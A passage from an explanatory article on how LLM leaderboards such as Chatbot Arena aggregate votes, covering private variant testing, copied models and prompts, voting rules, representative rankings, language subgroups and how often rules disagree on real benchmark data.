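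The two sides disagreed most about how much private testing can raise a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two estimates from simulations, about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 from testing 20. They can't both describe the same simulation, because testing more variants can't lower the expected best score. Arena objected that the size of the gain came from a variance that Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. Its own estimate was a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

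Arena's figure is plausible for luck alone. After 3,000 evenly matched battles, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical copies would on average score about 14 points too high. Larger gains require real differences in how much voters like the variants. Arena regards finding the best variant as a benefit to everyone, and the chosen model's improvement is real. Singh and colleagues address a different concern with a simulation in which a weaker family of models outranks a stronger one because the weaker family's developer tested several variants while the other developer submitted only one. A gap between two companies' scores may therefore partly reflect how many variants each tested.

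Entering extra versions also gives a developer more data. Singh and colleagues report that going from one variant to three raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. They then trained a model on different mixtures of data. As the share from Arena rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena. Its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, fell slightly. Arena answered that ArenaHard uses a language model as judge, so the result can't establish a gain on the live leaderboard. The experiment suggests that training on Arena's prompts helps a model on Arena's kind of test, but it doesn't show how many places the model would gain on the leaderboard.

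How often Arena samples a developer's models affects how much data the developer receives. Google and OpenAI each had a single model that reached 34% of a day's battles, while the highest daily share for any one model was 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for the smaller company Reka. Arena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. It also said any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

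### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to permanently publish every variant's score and to limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. Arena has done neither. Instead, LMArena revised its *Chatbot Arena Policy* in 2025 to state that all developers may test multiple variants, and promised a public list of retired models from 15 June 2025. The Arena policy of October 2026 still allows multiple variants. Developers receive the results privately and can withdraw a model during testing.

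Other changes make it harder to benefit from a lucky private score. In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the model's score would be marked as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The 2026 policy applies a similar label to every model tested anonymously before release, but gives no threshold for fresh votes. For models listed through early release on Arena, the developer must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

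New votes reduce the advantage only gradually if the old ones still count. An 11-point bias from 3,000 private votes would fall to about 5.5 points after 3,000 new votes and to 1 point after 30,000 new votes. Hays and colleagues recommend leaving the private votes out of the public ranking, which would remove the bias immediately. A developer could still gain an advantage by publicly releasing several near-identical models, since each would collect its own new votes.

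### Do voters treat versions of one model differently?

The five-voter example depends on A beating its sibling B far more convincingly than C beats B. Bakshi and colleagues tested whether the 1.8 million Arena votes described earlier show this pattern. They reasoned from the theory of choice that when two answers are nearly alike, a voter compares the few details that differ, so the better answer should win more consistently. When the answers are very different, taste matters more.

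They added a multiplier k to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the log-odds of a win equal k times the difference in scores. For unrelated models, k is 1. The estimates for related models were higher:

| Relation between the models | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one laboratory | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

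At 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% predicted from the two models' results against shared opponents.

These figures leave out ties, which are more common between related models. Counting every tie as half a win, as LMSYS did, lowers the multiplier for versions to 1.19. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, with wide intervals. The pattern is fairly consistent, but the size of the effect for versions of one model depends on how the analyst handles ties.

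The effect on the leaderboard is small. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for family relations, models' scores changed by an average of 2.2 points and by no more than 8. No model moved more than three places, and no two models from the same family changed order. About 89% of the votes compared models from different families, so votes between models in the same family had little influence on the scores.

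By a rough calculation, one weak sibling would add little to a model's score on a large leaderboard. In one unusually lopsided case, a preview version of Yi-Large beat the standard version in 65% of their decisive votes, while Bradley-Terry predicted 55%. On a leaderboard of 427 models, those ten extra percentage points in one pairing would raise the winner's score by about 0.2 points on the Elo scale. A developer would need dozens of such siblings to close a 7-point gap. With only ten models, the same result would add about 8 points, so the trick in the five-voter example is a more practical threat to small leaderboards.

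The pairwise format also prevents siblings from splitting each other's votes. Bakshi and colleagues asked four language-model judges to choose among three answers at once. When the third answer came from a near-copy of one of the other two models instead of an unrelated model, the odds of choosing the outsider over the copied model rose by about 10%. Much of this increase may come from siblings doing well on the same prompts, because within individual prompts the average shift was only about 3% and could have been zero.

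### Ratings that ignore copied prompts too

Ranked pairs and maximal lotteries protect against copied models, but a leaderboard can also contain copied prompts. Anyone can submit the same request many times, so a developer could repeat the ones its model handles well. Voting rules don't protect against this because they treat each prompt's result as a vote and are designed to count every vote.

In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a rating method whose results don't change when exact copies of models or tasks are added. The method treats evaluation as a game between several players. When they apply it to language models, two players each choose a model and a third chooses a task. Each model player's payoff is its model's score on the task minus the other model's score. The task player's payoff is the size of that difference, so it favours tasks that separate the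 models.

The method then looks for a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a set of probabilities over the players' combined choices under which no player would do better on average by always making one fixed choice. A model's rating is the average change in payoff from always choosing it. The rating is zero at best, and more negative for worse choices.

Many equilibria can exist, so the method selects ratings in steps:

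1. Find the probabilities that make the largest gain from any fixed choice as small as possible.
2. Give that gain as a rating to the choices that reach it, and keep those ratings fixed.
3. Repeat with the remaining choices until each has a rating.

Each step is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. An exact copy of a model would bring the same gain as the original under any set of probabilities, so adding it only repeats an existing condition and leaves the smallest possible maximum unchanged. The same argument applies to copies of tasks.

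The five-voter example can be solved by hand as a game in which two players each name a model and the payoff is the margin between the two models. Both players name C, because it beats A and B. C is rated 0, and A and B are both rated −20, because each loses to C by 20 points. Removing B doesn't change the ratings of A or C. However, A and B get the same rating even though A beats B 5 to 0, because only results against C count.

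Marris and colleagues applied the method to 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place, each with its own strengths. Claude did well at generating code, for example, and Gemini at summarising. The researchers could not use Chatbot Arena's votes because the method needs results for every model on every task, while an Arena battle compares only two models.

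In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tested a related method against copied prompts. They compared 17 models on the 500 ArenaHard prompts, then added up to 500 redundant prompts chosen to make the leading model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, look bad. Its Elo rank had fallen substantially after 250 of them, but it stayed first under their method. Liu and colleagues warn that the judge, which was also Gemini 1.5 Pro, may have favoured its own answers. This is a reason to doubt the order of the models, but not the finding that the method's ratings withstood the copies.

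The guarantee covers only exact copies. Liu and colleagues found that near-copies changed the method's rankings gradually. They also say the method can handle tens of thousands of prompts but only tens of models, far fewer than the 427 in Text Arena.

Lanctot and colleagues question whether a rating should ignore copied tasks, since an evaluator could then no longer give an important task more weight by repeating it. On a public leaderboard, a repeated prompt may be spam or something many people want help with. Singh and colleagues found that removing duplicates eliminated about 20% of the prompts that Cohere received from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Arena's cap on votes for the most repeated prompts lets popular requests count more than once but limits how much each one can affect the ranking.

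## Whose preferences does a single winner stand for?

Nearly all the rules described so far start from the same information, a table of head-to-head rates. Two very different populations of users can produce the same table, as Haghtalab and colleagues show with six new models, A to F:

| Population | Share of users | Rankings, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Divided | 60% | ABCDEF |
| Divided | 40% | FEDCBA |
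| Mixed | 10% each | ABCFDE, CBDFEA, CDAFBE, AEBFDC, BEDFAC, ADEFCB, ADEFBC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA, ACDFEB |

In both populations, 60% of users prefer the model with the earlier letter in every pair. Copeland, Borda, ranked pairs and Kemeny-Young therefore rank the models alphabetically for both, as does Bradley-Terry on a balanced schedule. A maximal lottery gives A all the probability. More votes wouldn't distinguish the populations, because their true pairwise rates are identical.

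Suppose each user tries the top three models and keeps the one they like best. In the mixed population, everyone's favourite is A, B or C, but 40% of users in the divided population have only their three least favourite models to choose from.

The difference disappears because the table shows how many users made each choice, but not which choices came from the same person. F wins 40% of its votes against each of A, B and C in both populations. In the divided population, the same 40% of users prefer F to all three. In the mixed population, different users prefer F in each pair, and nobody prefers it to all three. To tell the populations apart, an operator would have to ask each user about several pairs and keep that user's answers together.

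The winner's own record is just as ambiguous, because A's average position is third in both populations. In the divided population, 60% rank A first and the other 40% rank it last. In the mixed population, 50% rank it first and 20% rank it last.

### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues measure this problem with *local stability*, a standard from the theory of committee elections. Let W be the top k models in a ranking. W is locally stable if every model x outside it satisfies:

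P(a user prefers x to every model in W) ≤ 1/k

A ranking is locally stable if this holds for every k. The idea is that a group of more than 1/k of the users should get one of the top k places if its members agree on a model. At most k − 1 separate groups can be that large, so there are enough places for all of them.

The stability ratio is k times the largest share of users who prefer the same outside model to everything in W. A ratio above 1 is a violation. In the divided population, the alphabetical ranking has a ratio of 0.8 for the top two, 1.2 for the top three and 2 for the top five. Moving F up to second place removes the violations, because each group's favourite is then in the top two.

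At k = 1 the limit is 100%, so local stability places no condition on the winner, which could be A, F or even C. A representative list can give each group a model it likes even if the groups don't agree on a single winner.

### Building a representative ranking

The method of Haghtalab and colleagues fills k places in rounds:

1. Find a lottery over small sets of models that meets the limit on average. This is easier than finding one set that meets it.
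2. From the sets in the lottery, choose the one that leaves the fewest users dissatisfied. A user is satisfied if, at least about a quarter of the time, the best model in the chosen set is as good for them as the best model in a randomly drawn set.
3. Set the satisfied users aside and repeat the process for the others, with about half as many places each time.

One way to turn this into a ranking is to select sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models and list them one after another, skipping any model already on the list. Another is to add one model at a time, choosing each one to suit the users who are still dissatisfied.

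Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the stability ratio of a single set is at most slightly above 16. The doubling method multiplies this bound by four, to about 64. At that ratio, the limit on the share of dissatisfied users falls below 100% only for lists of more than 64 models, so the method guarantees nothing for a top ten. The one-at-a-time method has no comparable guarantee. For short lists, the case for both methods therefore depends on simulations.

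### A test with simulated users

Haghtalab and colleagues used a public release of about 136,000 votes that Arena collected between April and July 2025. From these votes they calculated a Bradley-Terry ranking of 20 leading models for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, along with each category's share of the comparisons. They could not simply replay the votes, because their method has to choose which pairs each user compares.

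The users and their individual rankings were simulated. Each user belonged to one category and was given a random variation of that category's ranking. The probability of a variation was proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs it ordered differently from the category's ranking. At φ = 0.1 most users' rankings stayed close to their category's ranking, and at φ = 0.9 they varied widely.

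Bradley-Terry's ranking violated local stability for the top four and top five models at φ = 0.1 and for the top five at φ = 0.5. It had no violations at φ = 0.9, where users were too varied to form large groups. Both alternative methods satisfied local stability for every top-k set and φ tested.

The category data give a rough idea of how large the violations were. A March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro was the top model in two categories that together had 30% of the users, but Bradley-Terry ranked it sixth overall. At φ = 0.1, about nine in ten users share their category's favourite, so around 28% of all users would prefer the preview to every model in the top five. That share is about 1.1 times the 25% limit for a top four and 1.4 times the 20% limit for a top five.

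In one of the two categories, the second-best model was the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Bradley-Terry ranked first overall. In the other, it was a version of GPT-4o, which Bradley-Terry ranked second. Most of the users behind the violation would therefore still find their second choice at or near the top of the list. In the divided population, by contrast, 40% of users find only their bottom three models there. Local stability treats both cases as violations because it counts users who would prefer another model but doesn't measure how much they lose.

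In Haghtalab and colleagues' example rankings, all three methods put Gemini 2.5 Pro first at every level of φ.

Both alternatives need more work from each user. In example runs at φ = 0.5, the doubling method sampled 39,080 users and asked them for a median of 24 comparisons each, with a maximum of 95. The one-at-a-time method needed a median of 5 and a maximum of 45, but it sampled 74,150 users. A median of 5 seems feasible on a site like Arena, but 24 would be a lot to ask of a casual visitor. Each simulated user also had one fixed ranking, whereas a real person may prefer one model for code and another for letters.

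Stricter standards of representation would require even more information. One of them, *proportionality for solid coalitions*, applies to groups whose members all rank the same models above the rest, and gives larger groups more of the top k places. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that no deterministic procedure can check whether this standard is met if each user ranks only k models.

### Do speakers of different languages want different models?

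Real votes may also hide divided populations. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) looked for such populations in the same Arena release, using 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. Besides a global Bradley-Terry ranking, they fitted 388 rankings to groups of votes that shared a language, a language family, a task or a combination of these.

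The rankings differed a great deal by language. Each of the global top five was, on average across the language-family rankings, 5 to 14 places away from its global rank. Grok 4 ranked third globally but last, at 52nd, in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa. Rankings for a language or language family also gave higher probabilities to the actual winners of their own votes than the global ranking did, but rankings for a task alone were little better than the global one.

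Moondra and colleagues conclude that the apparent noise in the global ranking is a mixture of groups that agree internally and conflict with each other. The pattern is probably weaker than their data suggest. A group needed only 50 votes, or about two appearances per model, and Bradley-Terry scores become extreme when a model has won all of its few battles. They also tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. Under these conditions, a small group can look united even if its members vote at random. In Italian creative writing, for instance, the fit ranked o3 above GPT-4.1 mini, although no chain of votes among the example's four models connected the two.

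Two other figures in the analysis are less striking than they seem. About 72% of decisive votes are canceled by another voter's opposite choice between the same two models. An average majority of 64% to 36% is enough to produce this, since 36 of every 100 votes on each side cancel. Voters who share one standard but apply it with some randomness could easily disagree that often. Moondra and colleagues put the top model's chance of beating the 50th at 53%, based on a 50-point gap on Arena's website, but 50 points on Arena's scale correspond to 57%.

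Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared languages more carefully in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*. They kept 23 models and the four most common languages from the same release, and held back a fifth of the votes for testing. They calculated a *robust lottery*, which gives each model a probability of being picked. These probabilities are set to make the lottery's lowest win rate, against any opponent in any language group, as high as possible.

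In the divided population, a maximal lottery always picks A, which never beats F among the 40%. A robust lottery picks A half the time and F half the time. Among the 60%, it ties with A half the time and loses to A the other half, for a win rate of 25% if a tie counts as half a win. Its win rate against F among the 40% is also 25%. No other lottery guarantees both groups a higher win rate.

On the Arena votes, the ordinary maximal lottery put nearly all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery spread its weight over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. The robust lottery raised the worst-off group's win rate on the held-back votes and modestly lowered the best-off group's. The worst-off group's gain is better evidence of real differences between languages, although part of it may come from relying less on chance results. The gap between win rates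 on the original votes and the held-back votes also fell, from about 6% to 2%.

The evidence on individual pairs is much weaker. For the five most disputed pairs, Khalaf and colleagues estimate a 42% to 47% chance that two randomly drawn language groups prefer different models. In the most disputed pair, English speakers preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the three other groups preferred Flash. But the English result rests on 54 votes and the others on 5, 10 and 17. Among 253 pairs, chance alone would produce some reversals like this.

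### Portfolios of rankings and models

Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the global ranking with a small portfolio of rankings. They count a vote as covered if any ranking in the portfolio gave the winning model at least a chosen probability of winning. Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking at the same threshold. At a threshold of 65%, one portfolio of five had rankings for Dutch creativity, Japanese maths, Arabic code, Romanian domain knowledge and Thai.

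This test is too easy to pass. Any ranking with wide gaps between the scores, together with its reverse, would cover every decisive vote, even if all the voters had voted at random. The 96% is therefore no evidence that users fall into five groups.

A portfolio of models would be more useful in practice. Moondra and colleagues estimate the chance that a given model would have been at least as good as the winner of each vote, and they count the vote as covered by that model if the chance is 80% or more. They built one portfolio by greedy search, which repeatedly adds the model that covers the most remaining votes, and another by integer programming, which looks for the smallest set of models that covers enough votes.

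| Number of models | Top of the global ranking | Integer programming | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6% | 16.2% | 29.5% |
| 6 | 20.9% | 39.3% | 61.1% |
| 10 | 34.5% | 51.9% | 73.5% |

Some of the improvement comes from leaving out near-copies. Three of the global top six were versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and adding the second raised coverage by less than one point. The integer-programming portfolio included only one of these versions, alongside Grok 4, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B.

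The exact percentages are less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro is first in both the global and the integer-programming lists, but it covers 10.6% of votes in one and 16.2% in the other, so the two lists seem to have different bases. No voter compared all six models, so the coverage figures are extrapolated from votes on single pairs, using the same 389 rankings whose small groups are the weak point of the analysis.

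### Who counts in the average?

A global ranking represents the people who happened to vote. In the four-language data of Khalaf and colleagues, 71% of the votes came from English prompts, 13% from Polish and 7% from Chinese. Votes from Polish prompts therefore had nearly twice the influence of those from Chinese prompts, although Polish has far fewer speakers. The size of each group can decide the winner. If the larger group in the divided population shrank from 60% to 49%, every majority would reverse and F would come first. Pooling groups that disagree can also create a cycle, as it did among the 20 voters earlier.

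An operator can choose how much each demographic group counts. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models, and weighted the results to match census data. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model for this combined population.

The favourite depended on age. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Many of the lower-ranked models were nearly tied, so chance must explain some of these shifts. But the groups were of similar size, so chance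 alone would not make the shifts by age about twice as large as those by politics or ethnicity.

Census weights count each person equally, so a small group that a model might harm gets no extra protection, which a safety evaluation may need to provide.

### One winner or several?

A single winner is most useful to someone who has to buy one model for everybody, such as an employer. With separate rankings, that buyer would have to combine them, and any way of doing so is another aggregation rule with its own definition of a winner. A single ranking is also easier to understand, and it leaves developers less room to advertise whichever of several hundred rankings they lead.

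A single ranking also makes the best use of scarce votes. A separate ranking for a language that supplies 5% of the votes would have confidence intervals about 4.5 times as wide as those of the full ranking, so ±10 points would become roughly ±45. Even English can be short of data. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that only three pairs of models in the same Arena release had at least 100 suitable English battles. Hays and colleagues found that wider intervals also increase the benefit of entering extra copies of a model.

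These arguments are much weaker for people who can choose their own model. A French speaker gains little from an average dominated by English prompts, and some languages have enough votes for their own leaderboard. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government, has about 137,000 decisive French-language votes on 116 models. That still averages only about 20 votes per pair of models.

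Petrova and colleagues use a compromise called *partial pooling*. Their statistical model gives each AI model one overall score, plus an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. All the votes contribute to the overall score, and the adjustments stay small unless the data support larger ones. An operator can then publish both a general ranking and group rankings without fitting a separate model for each group. Someone still has to decide which groups to include, and the method can't detect differences between groups that nobody recorded.

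A representative top group avoids that decision, because it identifies dissatisfied users from their answers alone. It suits a product that offers its users a choice of three or four models. It would be confusing as a general ranking, because the model in second place would no longer necessarily be the second best. In the divided population, F would move up to second even though it loses to every other model by a majority and 60% of users like it least. An operator could avoid this confusion by publishing the group as an unordered set next to the ordinary ranking.

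### A leaderboard for each prompt

Another option is to rank the models separately for each request, but direct voting can't supply enough data for this. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, note that only 0.6% of Arena's prompts concern the database language SQL. A stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so Arena would have to collect around a million votes in total.

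Frick and colleagues instead trained a language model to predict the ranking from the prompt. They replaced its output layer, which normally predicts the next piece of text, with one that gives a Bradley-Terry score for each of 130 AI models, and trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. For a company with many past prompts, the method averages the predicted win rates over those prompts and fits one ranking to the result. The top model in that ranking is the winner for the company's own mix of work instead of Arena's.

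On 41,507 new votes, the predictions beat the average leaderboard's by several times the margin by which the average leaderboard beat a coin toss. Frick and colleagues also built a router, which sends each prompt to the model expected to do best on it. In January 2025 the router took first place on Chatbot Arena, 25 points ahead of the previous leader, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 54% against that leader.

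The method accounts for what users ask but not who they are. If both groups in the divided population sent the same prompts, they would get the same leaderboard, and A would still rank first for the 40% who like it least.

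## How often do the rules name different winners on real data?

Most of the disagreements described so far come from examples built to produce them. On real data, the rules usually agree about first place and disagree about lower ranks. They tend to name different winners when the leading models are closely matched and have different strengths.

Lanctot and colleagues (2023) applied up to nine voting rules to results from several benchmarks, and several rules to early Chatbot Arena votes. *Game Arena* compares three rules on games of Werewolf, and *DashArena* (Wang and Deng, 2026) compares three on data dashboards built by AI models.

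| Results | Competitors | Rules compared | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 | 20 models | Copeland, ranked pairs, maximal lotteries | GPT-4 under all three |
| AgentBench, a set of agent tasks | 25 models | Eight voting rules | GPT-4 under seven, a three-way tie including GPT-4 under approval |
| Atari games | 8 programs | Nine voting rules | Rainbow under all nine |
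| Atari games, with a human and a random player added | 10 players | Nine voting rules | Rainbow under seven, the human under two |
| XLand, a simulated 3D world | 150 agents | Eight voting rules | Agent 119 under six, agents 12 and 20 under one each |
| Werewolf | 8 models | Elo, Copeland, ranked pairs | Gemini 3 Pro under all three |
| Dashboards | 7 models and a human baseline | Bradley-Terry, Thurstone-Mosteller, average win rate | GPT-5.5 under all three |

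Apart from the tie on AgentBench, the winner depended on the rule in two of the seven rows. We can't estimate from this how often the rules disagree in general, because the data sets are not a random sample and two of the rows share the same games.

Agreement among nine rules is also weaker evidence than it looks, because five of them (Copeland, ranked pairs, Kemeny-Young, Schulze and maximal lotteries) must choose a Condorcet winner whenever one exists. The other four are Borda; plurality, which counts only first places; approval voting, which gives a point to each of a voter's top few candidates; and the single transferable vote, which eliminates weak candidates and passes their votes to the next choice on each ballot. It is more useful to compare the first five rules, as a group, with the other four.

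### Clear winners

The Chatbot Arena votes come from 33,000 conversations that LMSYS released in July 2023. GPT-4 won a majority against each of its 19 rivals, Claude v1 did so against every model except GPT-4, and the pattern continued down to GPT-3.5 Turbo in fifth place. Such a clear order at the top leaves little room for the rules to produce different results, and Lanctot and colleagues found their rankings mostly consistent with the site's own Elo ratings.

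Lower in the rankings, small quirks moved models several places. Koala 13B was tenth under Copeland but seventh under repeated maximal lotteries. It tied with WizardLM 13B in their direct battles, so the lottery gave it a probability of 0.3%. That was enough to rank it level with WizardLM and ahead of three models with higher Copeland scores.

GPT-4's lead on AgentBench was even larger. It came first on seven of the eight tasks, and its Borda points amount to an average win rate of 98%. The two rules disagreed on fifth place, which went to ChatGLM2 under Borda and Claude Instant under Copeland.

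The Atari results allow a fuller check by hand. Each of 54 video games counts as one vote, which ranks eight game-playing programs by score. Rainbow won 295 of its 378 comparisons (seven rivals on each of 54 games), so it has 295 Borda points and an average win rate of 78%. Dividing each program's points by 378 gives the other win rates in the table. The last column shows the Elo ratings that Lanctot and colleagues published, with the lowest program set to zero.

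| Program | Copeland score | Average win rate | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 7 | 78.0% | 424 |
| Distributional DQN | 6 | 65.3% | 325 |
| Prioritised DDQN | 5 | 58.7% | 274 |
| Dueling DDQN | 3.5 | 53.2% | 238 |
| A3C | 3.5 | 49.5% | 213 |
| DDQN | 2 | 42.1% | 162 |
| Noisy DQN | 1 | 32.3% | 92 |
| DQN | 0 | 20.9% | 0 |

Rainbow is the Condorcet winner and also has the highest average win rate. The last two columns must give the same order because every pair meets on all 54 games, so the theorem about balanced schedules applies. The Copeland scores didn't have to give that order, but they do, except that Dueling DDQN and A3C tie.

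Only A3C's position changes much with the rule. It loses slightly more comparisons than it wins, but it has the top score in 12 games, more than any program except Rainbow. Plurality therefore ranks it second and the single transferable vote third, while most of the other rules put it fourth and Borda puts it fifth. A3C learns by a different kind of method from the other seven programs, which are all relatives of DQN, and this may explain why its best games differ from theirs.

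Lanctot and colleagues also tried Nash averaging, which uses scores instead of votes and lets an imaginary opponent choose which tasks count. On the Atari data, it put four programs in a tie for first place based on only four of the 54 games. On AgentBench, it gave all its weight to two of the eight tasks, most of it to the one task GPT-4 had not won. GPT-4 then tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Seven of the eight voting rules put GPT-4 alone in first place on the same results. Under the eighth, approval voting, GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 Turbo tied because each was in the top eight on every task.

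In Werewolf, a model got a vote over another each time it did better in the same game. Over 31,472 games, the eight models had Copeland scores of 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0, so each model won a majority of votes against every model ranked below it. Gemini 3 Pro led the Elo ratings by 27 points, and across 1,000 resamples of the games, the 95% intervals for its Copeland score and rank included only 7 and first place. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 were second and third, only 2 Elo points apart, and their order was uncertain under all three rules.

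The same games gave a less clear ranking when the researchers ranked pairs of models as teammates. Of the possible match-ups between the 28 pairs, 48% had produced no result. Three pairs tied for first under Copeland, and repeated maximal lotteries sorted the 28 into only six groups.

Bradley-Terry and average win rate were almost guaranteed to agree on Wang and Deng's data. Eight competitors form 28 pairs, so 120 tasks would give 3,360 comparisons if every pair were compared on every task, and their ranking used 3,325. On a schedule that close to balanced, the two rules can reverse only near-ties. The agreement with Thurstone-Mosteller is slightly more informative, but that model differs from Bradley-Terry only in the shape of one curve. Wang and Deng did not test a rule based on majorities, so their results don't show whether GPT-5.5 would also win under Copeland.

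### Where first place changed

Adding two players to the Atari data made the rules pick different winners. A human player had the top score in 19 of the 54 games and Rainbow in 11, so the human won under plurality and the single transferable vote. But the human did badly in many of the other games and beat only three of nine rivals by a majority. The human came seventh under Copeland, and Rainbow remained the Condorcet winner.

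A pairwise leaderboard would probably never show this split, because voters don't name an overall favourite. It would list the human in the lower half, with no sign that they were the best available choice for more than a third of the games.

The XLand results are the clearest case of a split among rules that a leaderboard might use. Google DeepMind built XLand to test how quickly agents adapt to unfamiliar tasks. Lanctot and colleagues took 150 agents from an internal leaderboard and treated 46 tasks as voters. When each agent had 13 tries at every task, three agents each came first under at least one rule:

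| Agent | Rivals beaten, out of 149 | Average win rate | Tasks in the top ten | First under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 119 | 148, and one tie | 76.9% | 19 | Copeland, ranked pairs, Schulze, maximal lotteries, plurality, single transferable vote |
| 20 | 148 | 80.2% | 25 | Approval |
| 12 | 147 | 80.4% | 20 | Borda |

Agent 119 lost to no other agent but had only the seventh-highest average win rate. It came first on eight tasks, twice as many as any other agent, but must have ranked far down on some of the others. With 150 agents competing, an agent can lose up to 149 Borda points on one bad task. Under Copeland, a bad task counts as one vote against the agent in its comparison with each rival that did better, no matter how many rivals finished between them.

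Agent 12 narrowly beat agent 20 under Borda, by 5,513 points to 5,498. Leaving out a single task on which agent 12 finished 16 places above agent 20 would have reversed their order. Many of the 150 agents were also variants of one another, and Borda is sensitive to which variants are included. Agent 20, for instance, is a larger version of agent 12 that trained for longer.

The Condorcet winner also depended on the number of tries per task. There was none with one try, it was agent 20 with two, three, five or eight, and it was agent 119 only with 13 tries. The team that built the agents told Lanctot and colleagues that agent 12, which Borda also chose, was the best one it had used in its single-agent experiments. This is weak support for Borda, because it is one team's judgement about different experiments.

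The rules also disagree in poker, though below first place. Ten models in *Game Arena* played 20,000 hands against each opponent, and the official ranking uses chips won per hand. GPT-5.2 won the most chips and beat all nine opponents, so it ranks first by either measure. Grok 4 ranks third by chips but had a winning record against only three opponents. It did best against GPT-5 mini, the weakest player, winning 90% of their matches.

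A rough Copeland count shows how far Grok 4 might fall. The ten models form 45 pairings, worth 45 points in all. GPT-5.2 has 9 points, o3 has 7.5 and GPT-5 mini has 2. If Grok 4 lost its other six pairings, it would have 3, and the remaining six models would share 23.5, an average of 3.9 each. Grok 4, which ranks third by chips, would then score below the average of six models it officially outranks. The same pattern appeared in the five-voter example, where A overtook C through a lopsided win over B.

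A poker player's goal, though, is to win chips, and a large win against a weak opponent is worth as much as an equally large win against a strong one.

### Seventy-two methods on maths problems

Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*. They gave 20 models 30 problems from each of four maths competitions and had every model attempt every problem 80 times. They ranked the models with 72 methods, including Bradley-Terry, Elo, Borda, Copeland and several spectral methods, and compared each ranking with the order of average accuracy.

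Depending on the competition, between 19 and 34 of the other 71 methods reproduced that order exactly. The average Kendall correlation was 0.93 to 0.95. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so a correlation of 0.94 means two rankings disagree on about six of them. These averages slightly overstate the agreement, because many of the 72 methods are variants of one another.

Every method that matched exactly ranked Qwen3-Thinking first. It led the second-place model by 7 to 10 percentage points of accuracy in every competition. A lead that large is hard to overturn, so these data provide little evidence about contests between nearly equal models.

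A few unusual rules produced the largest departures. Minimax ranks a model by its worst defeat, so a heavy loss to one opponent can push a good model far down. Its correlation was only 0.68 on one competition, or about 30 reversed pairs. Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes the models with below-average Borda scores, had a correlation of 0.76 on another.

Some of the milder disagreements depend on what counts as a vote. The voting rules treat each problem as a voter that ranks the models by how often they solved it. A model that solves a problem 80 times out of 80 gains as much over one that solves it 79 times as over one that never solves it, if no other model ranks between the two. Average accuracy treats the second gap as 80 times as large as the first. Even Borda, which matches the average win rate exactly once the votes are fixed, ordered the models differently from average accuracy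 in some competitions.

### Leaving out ties can change the Bradley-Terry winner

Hariri and colleagues also prove that Bradley-Terry and average accuracy can disagree about first place however much data there is. Their example needs only three models, here called P, Q and R, and eight problems:

- P alone solves three problems.
- P and Q both solve another three.
- Q and R both solve the last two.

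P has solved six problems, Q five and R two. A pair of models ties on a problem if both solve it or both fail. Without the ties, P beats Q by 3 to 2, P beats R by 6 to 2, and Q beats R by 3 to 0. P has the highest accuracy and, because it beats both other models, is the Condorcet winner. Yet a Bradley-Terry fit to these wins and losses gives strengths of about 4.47 for P, 4.60 for Q and 1 for R, which puts Q ahead of P by 5 points on the Elo scale.

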